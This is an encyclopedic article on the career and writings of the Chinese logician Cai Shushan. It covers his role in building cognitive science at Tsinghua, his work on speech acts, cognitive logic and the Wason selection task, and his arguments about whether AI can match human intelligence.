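# Cai Shushan (蔡曙山): career in logic, cognitive science and writing on artificial intelligence

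## Who is Cai Shushan, and what posts has he held?

Cai Shushan (蔡曙山), born in 1950, is a Chinese logician and philosopher of cognitive science. The documented part of his career was at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he directed the research base and the research centre through which the university took up cognitive science in the 2000s. Tsinghua now lists him as a retired professor. His books deal mostly with language, logic and cognition, and he has also written about artificial intelligence.

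Cognitive science is the joint study of mind and thinking by psychology, linguistics, philosophy, computer science, anthropology and neuroscience. Cai defines mind as the intelligent working of the brain and nervous system, cognition as the process that produces mind, and cognitive science as the study of that process and its laws. He accepts that animals have minds too under this definition. He takes his map of the six disciplines from a 1983 diagram by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which they overlap to yield eleven further fields, such as neurolinguistics and psycholinguistics. Logic is not one of the six, but Cai places it beside philosophy and computer science as a study of thinking, which allows a logician to work in the field.

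### Education and arrival at Tsinghua

Very little is on record about his education. The author note in Cai's *Cognitive science research and the development of related discipline* (2019) gives his year of birth, his posts and the letters "Ph. D.", but no university. The sources consulted do not show where or when he took his degrees, who supervised his doctorate, what he did before Tsinghua, or the year he arrived there.

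Cai's *认知科学与未来教育变革* (2024), an article on cognitive science and educational reform, has a footnote citing an appendix, in one of his books, about the motto of "my alma mater", Dushan Middle School. He may have grown up in Dushan County in Guizhou, the south-western province where he later held a university affiliation, but this is a guess based on the school's name. The article's notes also list his 1998 book on speech acts (things done by saying something, such as promising), so he was publishing monographs by his late forties.

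The 2019 paper is the main source for Cai's Tsinghua years. It has a 2019 identifier, but the English text is very probably a translation of a Chinese article from 2007. Cai's 2024 footnotes cite an article of the same title in a 2007 issue of *江西社会科学* (*Jiangxi Social Sciences*), and the paper's contents fit that date. The latest event he describes is a trip in October 2006, the latest item in his references is an interview from 2007, and he treats the rebuilding of Tsinghua's psychology department, which happened in 2008, as still to be done. The author note, which lists him as a professor of philosophy, therefore probably describes his position in about 2007.

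The translation is also rough. In the reference list, a report on "improving" human performance becomes one on "impairing" it, and the text credits "Chinese scholars" with bringing the six disciplines together, which seems inconsistent with the Pylyshyn diagram. The dates are usable, but any single word in the translation is weak evidence.

### How Tsinghua organised cognitive science

Cai's account is the only one available for the first two steps. He says that in 2001 the humanities and social sciences side of the university formed a cognitive science team with computer and information science and with medicine and neuroscience. The Institute of Psychology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the language institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also joined. He does not name the team's leader or mention his own part in it, so his account does not establish that he was at Tsinghua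 by 2001.

In October 2004 the team won a competition that the ministries of education and finance ran under "985", a state programme that gave extra funding to selected Chinese universities. The money came through a Ministry of Education scheme for major "innovation bases" in philosophy and the social sciences, and it funded the new Cognitive Science Innovation Base, which Cai directed. He doesn't say how much the team received. The choice of scheme may help to explain why a logician, rather than a neuroscientist, ran the base.

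The Psychology and Cognitive Science Research Center followed in April 2006, in the School of Humanities, again with Cai as director. Its stated aim was to develop psychology at Tsinghua and, through cognitive science, to rebuild the university's Department of Psychology. According to the department's own history, Tsinghua had a psychology department from autumn 1926 until 1952, when a nationwide reorganisation of universities merged it into Peking University.

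Cai planned to concentrate on two branches of psychology. The new centre would develop cognitive psychology with its own researchers and neuropsychology jointly with the university's brain research centre. He wanted both branches to become world-class, and he expected the joint work to strengthen cognitive science also. This was a reasonable choice for a university starting late, since it drew on expertise Tsinghua already had and did not require hiring for every branch of psychology at once.

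The department reopened in May 2008. It is hard to tell how much the centre contributed to this, because the department's history mainly traces its origins to the university's education research office, which had an applied psychology section from 1979, followed by a student counselling centre in 1987 (the first at any Chinese university) and a master's programme in applied psychology by 2003. The history calls the 2006 centre "an excellent platform" for theoretical research in a single sentence, and does not mention the 2001 team or the 2004 award. In December 2007 the university formed a preparatory committee under a vice president, Weihe Xie. The history lists Qiang Li, Yingyi Qian and Kaiping Peng as members but not Cai, though the list may be partial because it begins "members including".

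The official history therefore confirms that the centre existed and when it began, but not that it brought the department back. Cai was writing before the department's return, as the centre's director, and was describing an intention. Most likely, his centre was one of several contributors, and university administrators were in charge of the final step.

Tsinghua did later move closer to Cai's approach. On 10 April 2024 it set up the present Department of Psychological and Cognitive Sciences, with psychology as its declared foundation and cognition as its "distinctive feature". One of the department's two research directions, Cognition and Intelligence, applies science and engineering to questions such as the origin of consciousness. No source links Cai to the decision to set up the department.

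### Lessons from American universities

In October 2006, six months after the centre opened, Cai and colleagues visited Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the University of California, Berkeley, to see how each organised the field.

At Washington University, Cai looked at the Philosophy, Neuroscience, Psychology programme. It began in 1993 as an experimental project, became a research centre in 2003, and by the time of his visit trained both undergraduates and graduate students. Tsinghua was trying something similar, with a funded project in 2004 and a centre in 2006. The visit gave Cai a precedent for what Tsinghua might do next, especially in teaching, though it came too late to have inspired the centre itself.

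Illinois impressed him more. Its Beckman Institute brought together physical scientists, engineers, biologists and behavioural scientists in three research sections: biological intelligence, the interaction of human and computer intelligence, and molecular and electronic nanostructures. Cai thought it had succeeded where many universities try and fail, and he recommended it as a model. He reports almost nothing about Berkeley except that it had an institute that studied cognition in everyday life. Tsinghua opened a joint psychology centre with Berkeley in May 2008, the month the department reopened, but no source links the centre to his trip.

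These cases were part of a wider survey in which he also covered MIT, Brown and the University of California, San Diego, and counted more than sixty well-known universities in North America and Europe with a department or centre for cognitive science. The count supported his case for the field in China, where he thought it had received far too little attention compared with the Human Genome Project. He has also visited Harvard, though he does not say when. In a 2024 footnote, he recalls that Harvard debates the foundation of a modern university every year and answers "liberal arts".

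### The case from converging technologies

Cai relied heavily on one American document when he argued for putting money and staff into the field. By his account, the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce funded more than fifty scientists in 2000 to work out which subjects would lead the new century. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited the resulting 680-page report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which Cai's references date to 2002. Cai summarizes its conclusion as NBIC, which stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

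He quotes a forecast from it that within a century, or about five generations, nanotechnology would erase the boundary between natural and man-made molecular systems, genetics would lengthen lives, and machines would become more autonomous. Scientists would also build artificial neural networks and decipher human cognition. According to the forecast, these advances together might change the human species as much as acquiring spoken language did.

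Cai then argues that cognitive science comes first among the four. He relies on the report's claim that once scientists understand the how, why, where and when of thinking, nanotechnology can make it, biotechnology can implement it and information technology can control it. If the other three depend on understanding thought, the country that leads in cognitive science leads in everything that follows. He calls the field the "commanding height" of the century's science and says countries will have to compete for it.

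The passage alone does not support Cai's ranking. It describes what would become possible once thought is understood, but leaves open how long that will take. It also concerns only one kind of project, building things that think, and much other work in nanotechnology and genetics can proceed without a theory of mind. Cai's ranking follows only if one already believes that thinking machines are the main goal. He did seem to believe that in 2007, as the picture he draws from the report is of a robot with an artificial neural system modelled on the brain.

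He addresses one objection to the whole enterprise, that no system can fully know its own workings, so the human mind will never explain itself. He replies that human thought can be directed at itself. People are self-aware, as he thinks gorillas and other advanced primates are, and have language that can refer to itself. This shows that people can begin to study their own minds, but not that they can ever fully explain them. On that point he reports only that most scientists see no law against it.

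He also argues that none of the older disciplines can develop much further without cognitive science, because all of them depend on the brain and mind. He includes astronomy, geography and law, but doesn't explain what astronomers in particular would gain. The claim is more convincing for philosophy, the only case he develops. He says Western philosophy turned from the world to the knowing subject, then to language and, from the mid-1970s, to the mind, and that only advances in brain science made the last step possible. Chinese philosophy, he writes, had stayed with the knowing subject and the vocabulary of classical German thought. It had skipped the analysis of language and had not begun to absorb cognitive science. This was blunt criticism for a professor in a Chinese philosophy department to publish, and it helps explain his interest in a new psychology department.

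Cai led the team that translated the report into Chinese, and Tsinghua University Press published the translation in 2010. In *综合的时代* ("The Age of Synthesis"), Cai (2022) names the appearance of cognitive science, which he dates to 1975, and that of NBIC in 2000 as the two most important developments in science in the last quarter of the twentieth century. In 2024 he was still citing the report, in support of a proposal to match school and university teaching to the levels of human cognition.

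### Guizhou, later titles and retirement

Besides Tsinghua, Cai has been affiliated with Guizhou Minzu University. It is the only institution in the byline of his paper on the five levels of human cognition, which he orders from the neural level up to culture. The paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Human Cognition*, in an English translation by Ye Qingqing. Its author note lists the Guizhou university's College of National Culture and Cognitive Science ahead of his two Tsinghua affiliations, but gives no job title or dates. Cai published the Chinese version in 2015, so the Guizhou affiliation probably dates from around then or later. In 2019 he published an article on scientific writing in the Guizhou university's own journal, which is a weak sign that the connection lasted.

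His titles at Tsinghua changed over the years, and the available notes do not line up neatly.

| Source | Date | Position | Base or centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, on related disciplines | 2019 identifier, probably describes 2007 | Professor, Department of Philosophy; researcher, Center for Science Technology and Social Research | Director, Cognitive Science Innovation Base; director, Psychology and Cognitive Science Research Center |
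| Cai, on the five levels | Probably 2015 or later | Affiliated with the Department of Psychology and with Guizhou Minzu University | Center for Psychology and Cognitive Sciences, no title given |
| Cai, on the age of synthesis | October 2022 | Professor and doctoral supervisor, Department of Psychology | Director, Psychology and Cognitive Science Research Center |
| Cai, on educational reform | 2024 | Professor and doctoral supervisor, School of Social Sciences | Director, Cognitive Science and Technology Research Center |

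The clearest change is Cai's move from philosophy to psychology, which must have happened in or after May 2008 because there was no psychology department before then. In his notes, the centre's name changes from "Psychology and Cognitive Science" in October 2022 to "Cognitive Science and Technology" in 2024. The university may have renamed the centre, or Cai may have taken over a different one, but it is unclear from the notes which happened.

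Tsinghua University lists Cai on its *Emeritus* page, but neither that page nor his fuller Tsinghua entry gives a retirement date. The fuller entry lists his fields as the psychology of language and of thought, linguistic logic, the philosophy of language and of mind, and cognitive science. In the 2024 journal note, he is still a professor and a director. The fuller entry may be later than the note, since its copyright line runs to 2025. He may also have kept a centre after leaving his chair, or the journal may have printed an old description of him. He turned 74 in 2024, and the department is the better authority on its own staff, so it is safest to say that he has retired from his professorship but was still using a director's title in 2024.

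No editorial post, office in a learned society or advisory appointment could be confirmed for Cai. He wrote for the first issue of the *Journal of Human Cognition*, which also published the translation of his 2007 article, but he could not be confirmed as one of its editors. His 2024 article cites the general preface of a book series, printed in his own *认知科学导论* (*Introduction to Cognitive Science*, 2021). Series editors usually write such prefaces, so he may have edited that series, though the citation does not name an editor.

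## What did he write on logic, language and cognition?

Cai began with the logic of language and later argued that logic and psychology belong together within cognitive science. The earliest dated book on his own list of works is *Speech Acts and Pragmatic Logic* (言语行为和语用逻辑), which the China Social Sciences Press published in 1998. It takes up speech act theory, which began in Britain and the United States.

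### Speech acts and illocutionary logic

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that people often use sentences to do things. Someone who says "I apologise" is apologising, not describing an apology. Austin separated three acts within a single utterance. When someone says "The ice is thin" as a warning, saying the words with their usual meaning is the locutionary act, warning the listener is the illocutionary act, and scaring the listener off the ice is the perlocutionary act. A warning is still a warning if the listener ignores it, so one can study the conditions for warning separately from its effects.

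The American philosopher John Searle generalised this. According to Cai, Searle treated all speech as action, reclassified speech acts and wrote them in symbols. Searle and the logician Daniel Vanderveken then built illocutionary logic, which they set out in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (1985). *La logique illocutoire* (1986) introduced the book to French-speaking philosophers.

In this theory a simple illocutionary act has the form F(P), where F is a force, such as promising or asserting, and P is the content to which the speaker applies it. In "I promise to come", F is promising and P is the proposition that the speaker will come. "I predict that I will come" has the same P but a different F. Ordinary logic deals with when P is true and what follows from it, and illocutionary logic also studies when a speaker succeeds in performing F(P), which depends on several conditions.

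| Condition | In "I promise to come" | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Point of the act | The speaker takes on an obligation to come | There is no promise |
| Content | P is something the speaker will do later | There is no promise: "I promise it rained yesterday" only stresses an assertion |
| Background | The speaker takes for granted that coming is possible and that the listener wants it | If the assumption is false, the promise is defective but can still stand |
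| Sincerity | The speaker expresses an intention to come | If the speaker has no such intention, the promise is insincere but still binding |

Vanderveken's two-volume *Meaning and Speech Acts*, which Kronfeld reviewed, gives a formal account of when a speech act succeeds and when it is satisfied. A promise succeeds when the speaker makes it, but it is satisfied only if the speaker keeps it.

The theory also covers the further commitments a speaker takes on. A speaker who promises to come also undertakes to come, which is a weaker act with the same content. A speaker who promises to come and bring the documents is committed to coming. Some combinations are self-defeating, such as "I promise to come and I don't intend to", in which the speaker expresses an intention and then denies having it. These relations resemble deduction, but they link acts as well as statements.

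It is not clear what Cai added to this theory. No review of the 1998 book could be found, and his later summary of the theory credits its main steps to Austin, Searle and Vanderveken. The book's title suggests that he wanted to place speech acts within a wider "pragmatic logic", a logic of language in use. His later work on signs shows why that might have appealed to him, but not which results in the book were his own.

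### Syntax, semantics and pragmatics

In 2006 Cai wrote a paper on the division of the study of signs into syntax, semantics and pragmatics. The division comes from semiotics, the general theory of signs. *Logical semantics* describes it as a distinction between three kinds of relation that signs can have, so all three studies may concern the same language.

In his paper on the levels of cognition, Cai describes syntax as the study of how signs are arranged, semantics as the study of how they relate to their meanings, and pragmatics as the study of how they relate to the people who use them. He puts Noam Chomsky's formal grammar under syntax, Richard Montague's formal treatment of meaning under semantics, and speech act theory under pragmatics.

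Cai also thinks that pragmatics contains semantics, which in turn contains syntax. He calls processing from syntax up to pragmatics "bottom-up" and the reverse "top-down". For example, a grammar can determine whether "I promise to come" is well formed, and a theory of meaning can specify what would make it true that the speaker comes. But whether anyone has promised anything depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances. If pragmatics is the widest of the three, a logic of speech acts is arguably the widest logic of language.

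Cai was sympathetic to Chomsky as well as to pragmatics. He published an article on Chomsky in 2006 and ranks him with Descartes and Darwin. He accepts Chomsky's view that humans have an inborn capacity for language and that all human languages share one underlying grammar. He says experiments later confirmed the inborn capacity, but he names none there, and linguists still disagree about how much of grammar is inborn.

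He also groups formal languages with natural ones. A diagram he credits to a 2010 book divides symbolic language into natural languages, such as Chinese and English, and artificial languages, which include Esperanto and the languages of first-order and modal logic. On this view, a logician's notation is a human language, so it makes sense to ask how people use it. Frege, the founder of modern logic, had wanted to keep such questions out of logic.

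### Cognitive logic

Between 2004 and 2009 Cai set out what he called cognitive logic, in Chinese journals and at an international congress. He took the disciplines of cognitive science and gave each a matching kind of logic:

| Discipline | Matching logic |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | Philosophical logic |
| Linguistics | Logic of language |
| Psychology | Mental logic |
| Computer science | Logic of artificial intelligence |
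| Anthropology | Logic of culture and evolution |
| Neuroscience | Logic of the nervous system |

This matching is a useful overview because it brings together work that logicians and psychologists had done separately, but it is much less than a logical system. By itself it gives no rules of inference that the six would share, and "logic" may not mean the same thing in each row. A logic of language can define which arguments are valid, while a logic of the nervous system might only describe how neurons behave, and that behavior can't be fallacious.

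In a 2009 article in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), one of the country's leading journals in the field, Cai argued that psychology and logic had split and that cognitive science was bringing them back together. In his account, psychology had kept to the lower three steps of a single process (sensation, perception and mental images), while logic took the upper three (concepts, judgements and reasoning). Once psychologists began to study reasoning as well, this division no longer matched what either discipline was doing. He cited Philip Johnson-Laird's work on mental models and Lance Rips's experiments on how people construct proofs.

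The split rested on a serious argument by Frege, which Chen Bo sets out in *弗雷格的反心理主义及其困境* ("Frege's anti-psychologism and its difficulties"). Frege argued that ideas are private and differ from person to person, and that psychology finds out only how people do think, so neither can explain why logical laws hold for everyone or how people ought to reason. He also distinguished how someone came to accept a law from what justifies it. Chen Bo doesn't find the argument decisive. Frege had to put thoughts in a "third realm", outside both the physical world and individual minds, and it is hard to explain how anyone grasps thoughts there or why false thoughts would exist there.

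Others also reopened the question. van Benthem (2007), in *Logic and Reasoning*, written for a journal issue on "the new psychologism", asked whether facts about human reasoning matter to logic. Some versions of that movement are more cautious than Cai's. Chen Can (2020), in *"逻辑心理主义"的批判与重建* ("Logical psychologism, criticised and rebuilt"), describes one that treats the rules of logic as valid independently of experience and studies how information and beliefs affect people's use of them. Rudnicki and Łukowski (2024), in *What Should the Logic Formalizing Human Cognition Look Like?*, consider using logic to predict how people will reason, without claiming to say what reasoning ultimately is. Either version would allow the cooperation Cai wanted without making validity depend on psychology.

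Cai later made a broader complaint about deduction in his article on the age of synthesis. He cites Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent and sufficiently rich mathematical system contains a truth it can't prove. He concludes that deduction cannot exhaust the truths of a system, and he welcomes a shift towards induction and synthesis. His conclusion about deduction is a fair reading of Gödel, given the usual technical conditions on the system. But the theorem doesn't support the shift, because it doesn't show that induction reaches the truths deduction misses. Mathematicians can often prove the missing truth by deduction in a stronger system.

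### The Wason selection task

Cai's main evidence that logic needs psychology is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. As Fu Qingfang (2005) describes it in *推理能力与逻辑规则* ("Reasoning ability and logical rules"), participants see four cards, showing E, K, 4 and 7, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants have to say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

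The answer is E and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so E needs checking for an odd number and 7 for a vowel. K doesn't matter because the rule doesn't cover consonants, and 4 doesn't matter because any letter behind it would be allowed.

Very few people get this right. Fu reports that 50% chose E and 20% chose E and 4. If these are separate groups, as the wording suggests, about 70% left out the 7. The figures are second-hand and results vary between experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

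The task is difficult because it requires two patterns of inference, and participants seem to find modus ponens much easier than modus tollens. Modus ponens infers q from "if p then q" and p, which is enough to choose E. Modus tollens infers not-p from "if p then q" and not-q. It leads to choosing 7, because a card with an odd number must not have a vowel.

Cai draws three conclusions, citing his own 2013 article on the psychology of scientific discovery. He says that the logic people actually use depends on experience, and that a universal logic independent of experience exists at most as a logician's ideal. He also says that logical and psychological processes are intertwined when people reason. He holds that correct forms of inference still restrain and correct people's thinking, and he describes modus ponens as innate and modus tollens as acquired.

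No published reply to Cai on this point could be found, but objections in the wider literature on the task apply to him. Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001), in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, argue that existing explanations did not adequately account for how participants understand the task's key expressions. This could make a large difference, because someone who takes "one side" to mean the side facing up has to turn over only E, the most common answer in Fu's figures. Such a person has misread the instructions but reasoned correctly. Chen (2003), in *「規範性理性」在「Wason選擇作業」上所扮演的角色*, a Taiwanese master's thesis on the role of normative rationality in the task, separately tested how participants interpreted the rule and found that at least 30% had made logically consistent choices, far more than the usual scoring suggests.

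This objection weakens Cai's claim that people's minds are not "logical", since some of the apparent errors may be misreadings, but it supports his claim that logic and psychology depend on each other. A researcher who wants to know whether someone reasoned validly has to find out how that person understood the rule, which is partly a job for psychology.

Another possible defence of the participants is that they were using a different standard. *Human Reasoning* describes how psychologists of reasoning have moved from classical logic as the only standard towards a Bayesian approach, which looks at degrees of belief. Some Bayesians have argued that the common choices are rational ways of gathering evidence. In *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, Vindrola and Crupi (2022) compared the Bayesian accounts and added their own, based on how accurate a person's beliefs will be after turning the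 cards. They concluded that all of the accounts support Wason. If they are right, the common choices are mistakes by the Bayesian standard too.

Cai's claim about intertwined processes seems well supported, but his denial of a universal logic doesn't follow from the experiment. That people often miss the 7 shows how they reason, but the 7 is still relevant to the rule. Calling its omission an error already assumes a standard that most participants failed to meet. The claim about experience also needs a comparison between the abstract cards and rules about familiar matters, such as a minimum drinking age. Psychologists have run versions like that, and people usually do much better on them, so Cai could have made a stronger case.

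His view also has an internal tension. If modus ponens is innate, then people have at least one piece of logic that they did not get from experience, and presumably they all have it. He might fairly answer that one shared rule is not a whole universal logic, but then his denial of a universal logic is weaker than it sounds. The task doesn't show that the rule is innate either, because adults who choose E could have learned the pattern in childhood. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* reviews sixteen theories of the task, ranging from formal rules to heuristics and neural models. With so many competing explanations, the pattern of choices is weak evidence for Cai's particular mechanism.

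### The main books

The dates and publishers below come from the notes to Cai's articles. The year for the book on natural language comes from a footnote that gives the title in garbled English but very probably refers to the same book.

| Book | Year and publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Speech Acts and Pragmatic Logic* (言语行为和语用逻辑) | 1998, China Social Sciences Press | Speech acts and the logic of language in use |
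| *Language, Logic and Cognition* (语言、逻辑与认知) | Not established | Collected papers on the logic and philosophy of language |
| *Studies in the Formal Theory of Natural Language* (自然语言形式理论研究) | 2010, People's Publishing House | Co-written study of formal approaches to natural language |
| *Introduction to Cognitive Science* (认知科学导论) | 2021, People's Publishing House | General introduction to the field, part of a series |
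| *I Speak, Therefore I Am* (我言，故我在) | 2024, People's Publishing House | Language, thinking and culture as higher-order cognition |

No reliable record was found of a review or prize for any of these books. The only distinction on record is for his 2010 translation of the American report on converging technologies. According to Cai, a reading campaign for central government bodies chose the translation in 2011 as its only recommended title in science and technology.

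The 2024 book probably resulted from a major grant from the National Social Science Fund, since its subtitle matches the project title that Cai gave in 2022 almost word for word. Its main title changes Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" into a claim about language, and Cai cites the book together with a 2020 article on the place of language in human cognition. He had already stated the idea very strongly in his paper on the levels of cognition, writing that a person can reach the world only through language and knows nothing apart from it. That is hard to reconcile with his own view that animals perceive and remember without symbolic language, unless he means "know" in a sense that applies only to humans.

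## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence, and what has he argued?

Cai came to artificial intelligence through the philosophy of language, mostly that of John Searle, whose theory of speech acts he already knew well. His earliest known paper on the subject, "How philosophers understand artificial intelligence", appeared in 2001 in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence* (2017), which Cai wrote with the Tsinghua doctoral student Xue Xiaodi, is his fullest known statement on AI. It cites the 2001 paper for the claim that no computer had yet met the standard of Searle's Chinese room.

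In 2007 the journal *Academics* published Cai's dialogue with Searle, which covered twelve questions about philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Cai and Xue cite it for the stronger claim that digital computers will never acquire human intelligence. Cai also recalls talking with Searle about language and society when Searle chaired a forum at Tsinghua, though this may have been a separate conversation. According to a 2007 newspaper article, Searle held that animals use language only to express things, while humans also use it to represent things and so to build a society. A banknote, for example, is worth something only because people represent it as having value.

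### The Chinese room

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* dates the argument to a 1980 article. Cai and Xue give 1999, which is probably the date of a later summary. Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a program for answering Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His answers lead the people outside to think that someone in the room speaks Chinese, but he understands none of it. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

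Searle's argument rests on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. The second claim means that rules for arranging symbols don't by themselves give the symbols a meaning. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

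One standard reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system (the man, the program and the stock of characters) understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the program and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think the memorised program could still produce understanding that the man himself has no access to. Others suggest putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs to connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle answered that the cameras would only send in more symbols.

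Searle regarded the brain as a biological machine, and thought that another machine might have a mind if it could do what the brain does physically, and not merely simulate it. In his paper on building cognitive science, probably from 2007, Cai reports Searle's belief that future biological computers, built on the principles of cognitive neuroscience, might have human intelligence. Cai evidently shared this hope, since he went on to imagine such machines in schools, farms and ports.

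He also wrote there that "artificial neural network systems" would be intelligent. He was most likely thinking of hardware that works as a brain does, so this probably wasn't a forecast of today's AI. Today's neural networks are programs that run on digital chips, and Searle thought that a program simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would still understand nothing.

### The five levels of cognition

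In 2015 Cai published the five-level scheme of human cognition that he later applied to AI. From lowest to highest, the levels are neural, psychological, linguistic, thinking and cultural. The psychological level includes perception, attention, mental images and memory. Animals share the first two levels, which he calls lower-order cognition. The other three make up higher-order cognition, which he thinks only humans have.

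Each level builds on the ones below it, so language requires perception and memory, and human thinking requires language. The higher levels also contain the lower ones and affect them in turn. Culture, for example, can influence how a person reasons or what they notice. Cai sees the order as a record of evolution, in which people have kept the abilities the mind gained at each stage.

Language is central because specifically human cognition begins with it. Cai and Xue say that words let people form abstract concepts, make judgements with them and reason from those judgements. Words also let people inherit knowledge, whereas each animal has to learn from its own experience.

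They go further and endorse a strong form of the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, which holds that language determines thought. Few linguists now accept this, and it fits badly with some of Cai's own evidence. He describes Roger Shepard's experiments on mental rotation, in which people took longer to judge a letter the further it had been turned, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Cai counts this as thinking in images, so by his own account some thinking needs no words. Also, some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. The linguist Yuan Yulin (2023) takes a more moderate position in *人工智能大飞跃背景下的语言学理论思考* ("Theoretical reflections on linguistics amid AI's great leap"). In his view, people often think by talking to themselves, but language is mainly for communication and is not the same thing as thought.

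Cai also claims that the five levels cover everything cognitive science studies. He finds support in a cognitive neuroscience textbook whose fourth edition moved a chapter on the two halves of the brain forward, so that the chapters now roughly follow his order. This is weak evidence, because authors rearrange chapters for many reasons, and Cai complains that the book has no chapter on thinking. No published criticism of the five levels, or reply from Cai, has been found, though Chinese journals may well contain both.

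### The advisory report on AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. By Cai and Xue's account, on 15 March, the day of the last game, the General Office of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Ministry of Education issued a notice asking experts for advice, a precise definition of AI and proposals for how to respond. The article is an expanded version of the report Cai submitted. It appeared in Peking University's journal of philosophy and social sciences in 2016 and in English in July 2017. The article is the only source for the story of the notice, and it is not clear what officials did with the advice.

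The official request may explain why the article reads as if it were telling officials not to panic. Cai and Xue acknowledge AlphaGo's achievement. They explain that it combined one neural network that predicted moves, another that estimated the chance of winning, and a search that looked further into the most promising moves. By their count, Go has about 10<sup>171</sup> possible arrangements, too many for any program to check. But they see no essential difference between AlphaGo, the chess computer Deep Blue and a robot on an assembly line, because each beats people only at a specialised job. They note that cars outran people long ago without causing panic.

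They then compare AI with people at each of the five levels and conclude that it has not caught up at any of them.

At the **neural level**, Cai and Xue say that AlphaGo's "neural network" has nothing to do with human neural activity, and that machines are far behind people in the five senses and behind even some insects and fish in feeling. They overstate the first point, because the brain did inspire artificial neural networks, though the resemblance is loose. Machines now recognise speech and images very well but are much weaker at smell and taste. Better sensors wouldn't settle whether a machine feels anything.

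At the psychological level, their example is a man who leaves his bicycle by a tree, comes back from another direction and recognises it immediately. They thought an AI system might fail at this, but current systems routinely recognise objects from new angles. Elsewhere they say that AI can't compete with an infant at recognising faces. That was doubtful even in 2016, because a Google system had done better than people on a standard test of matching photographs of faces in 2015.

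At the **linguistic level**, Cai and Xue used the example of the Chinese verb 吃, "eat". People say "eat rice" for having a meal and "eat the cafeteria" (吃食堂) for having a meal in the cafeteria. "Eat a table" can sometimes mean attending a banquet, but "eat a classroom" and "eat a playground" are unacceptable. Native speakers can easily tell which phrases are acceptable, but Cai and Xue thought this extremely difficult for a computer. They attributed the difficulty to the gap between natural language and the unambiguous binary language of machines.

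This was a good example against the AI of earlier decades. In *Large Language Models and the Restructuring of the Cognitive Paradigm*, Guo and Liang describe how systems based on symbolic rules struggled to represent natural language because the number of possible combinations grew unmanageable. Someone writing such rules would have to explain why a cafeteria can follow "eat" and a classroom can't, then do the same for thousands of other verbs. A language model instead learns to predict the next word from a vast amount of text, in which "eat the cafeteria" is common and "eat a classroom" hardly ever occurs, so nobody has to write the rule. It also stores words as long lists of numbers, which helps it extend what it has learned to phrases it hasn't seen.

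Current models easily handle phrases like these and much subtler ones. The argument from binary code was weak anyway. Storing everything as ones and zeros doesn't determine which languages a computer can process, just as the electrical pulses in people's neurons don't stop them from speaking Chinese.

**Thinking level.** Cai and Xue accepted that AI had already overtaken people in work that depends mainly on calculation and reasoning. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that it hadn't caught up at any level, unless they meant each level as a whole. They thought AI lacked intuition, insight and the ability to make something new out of existing knowledge, as Archimedes did in his bath. Judged by results, that claim no longer holds, because AI systems have proved theorems that people had been unable to prove. All AI systems were narrow in 2016, but a single model can now write software,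 translate a contract and work on a proof.

**Cultural level.** Cai and Xue mention software that wrote poems in the style of Li Bai, the eighth-century poet, and say that the results couldn't compare with his own. That may well have been true of the software, but their other examples don't show much about machines. A seal by the artist Qi Baishi may be priceless and an imitation worthless, but the same would be true if a skilled human forger had made the imitation. They also point out that nobody considers the last forty chapters of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, which they attribute to Gao E, as good as Cao Xueqin's first eighty. Gao E was human, so the comparison shows only that great writers are hard to replace.

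The five levels also poorly predicted the order in which machines would improve. Cai and Xue reason that since higher-order cognition is beyond chimpanzees, it must be even further beyond machines without emotions. This assumes that machines have to develop in the same order as animals, mastering perception before language and language before thinking. That order may describe how human abilities evolved, but engineers don't have to follow it. Computers were beating chess champions long before they could hold a conversation, and they became fluent in many languages while robots were still clumsy with everyday objects.

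### From "never" to ChatGPT

Cai and Xue's final conclusion, based on Searle's Chinese room argument, is that digital computers will never acquire human intelligence. They add that AI will therefore not outperform human intelligence in the foreseeable future. This doesn't follow, because Searle assumes that the program answers as well as a Chinese speaker and questions only whether anything in the room understands. If his argument works, it applies even to a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. AlphaGo is an example of performance without understanding, since Cai and Xue say both that it surpassed people at Go and that it doesn't understand what Go is.

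For the same reason, it is a mistake to describe the Chinese room as a harder Turing test that no computer has passed. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge can't reliably tell its answers from a person's. The Chinese room has no pass mark because it is an argument that good answers are not enough to show understanding.

The article ends with an exception that recalls Cai's earlier hopes. Cai and Xue say humans can create beings with minds, and cite the biologist Craig Venter's "synthetic life", which they think probably has a mind. In 2010 Venter's team announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome. But bacteria have no brain or nervous system, so they have no mind by Cai's own definition. Still, the example suggests that he had kept Searle's distinction and applied "never" only to digital computers, not to everything people might build.

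Cai returned to AI in a 2020 paper on the evolution of life, but what the paper argues could not be determined. His views had clearly changed by 2024, when he published *我言，故我在：兼论人类和计算机两种语言智能* ("I speak, therefore I am: on the language intelligence of humans and computers"), an article with the same main title as his book of that year. In the article, he defines language intelligence as intelligence that arises from symbolic language, and says that both humans and computers have it. He ranks ChatGPT above AlphaGo in intelligence and cognitive ability, and expects it to behave more like a human.

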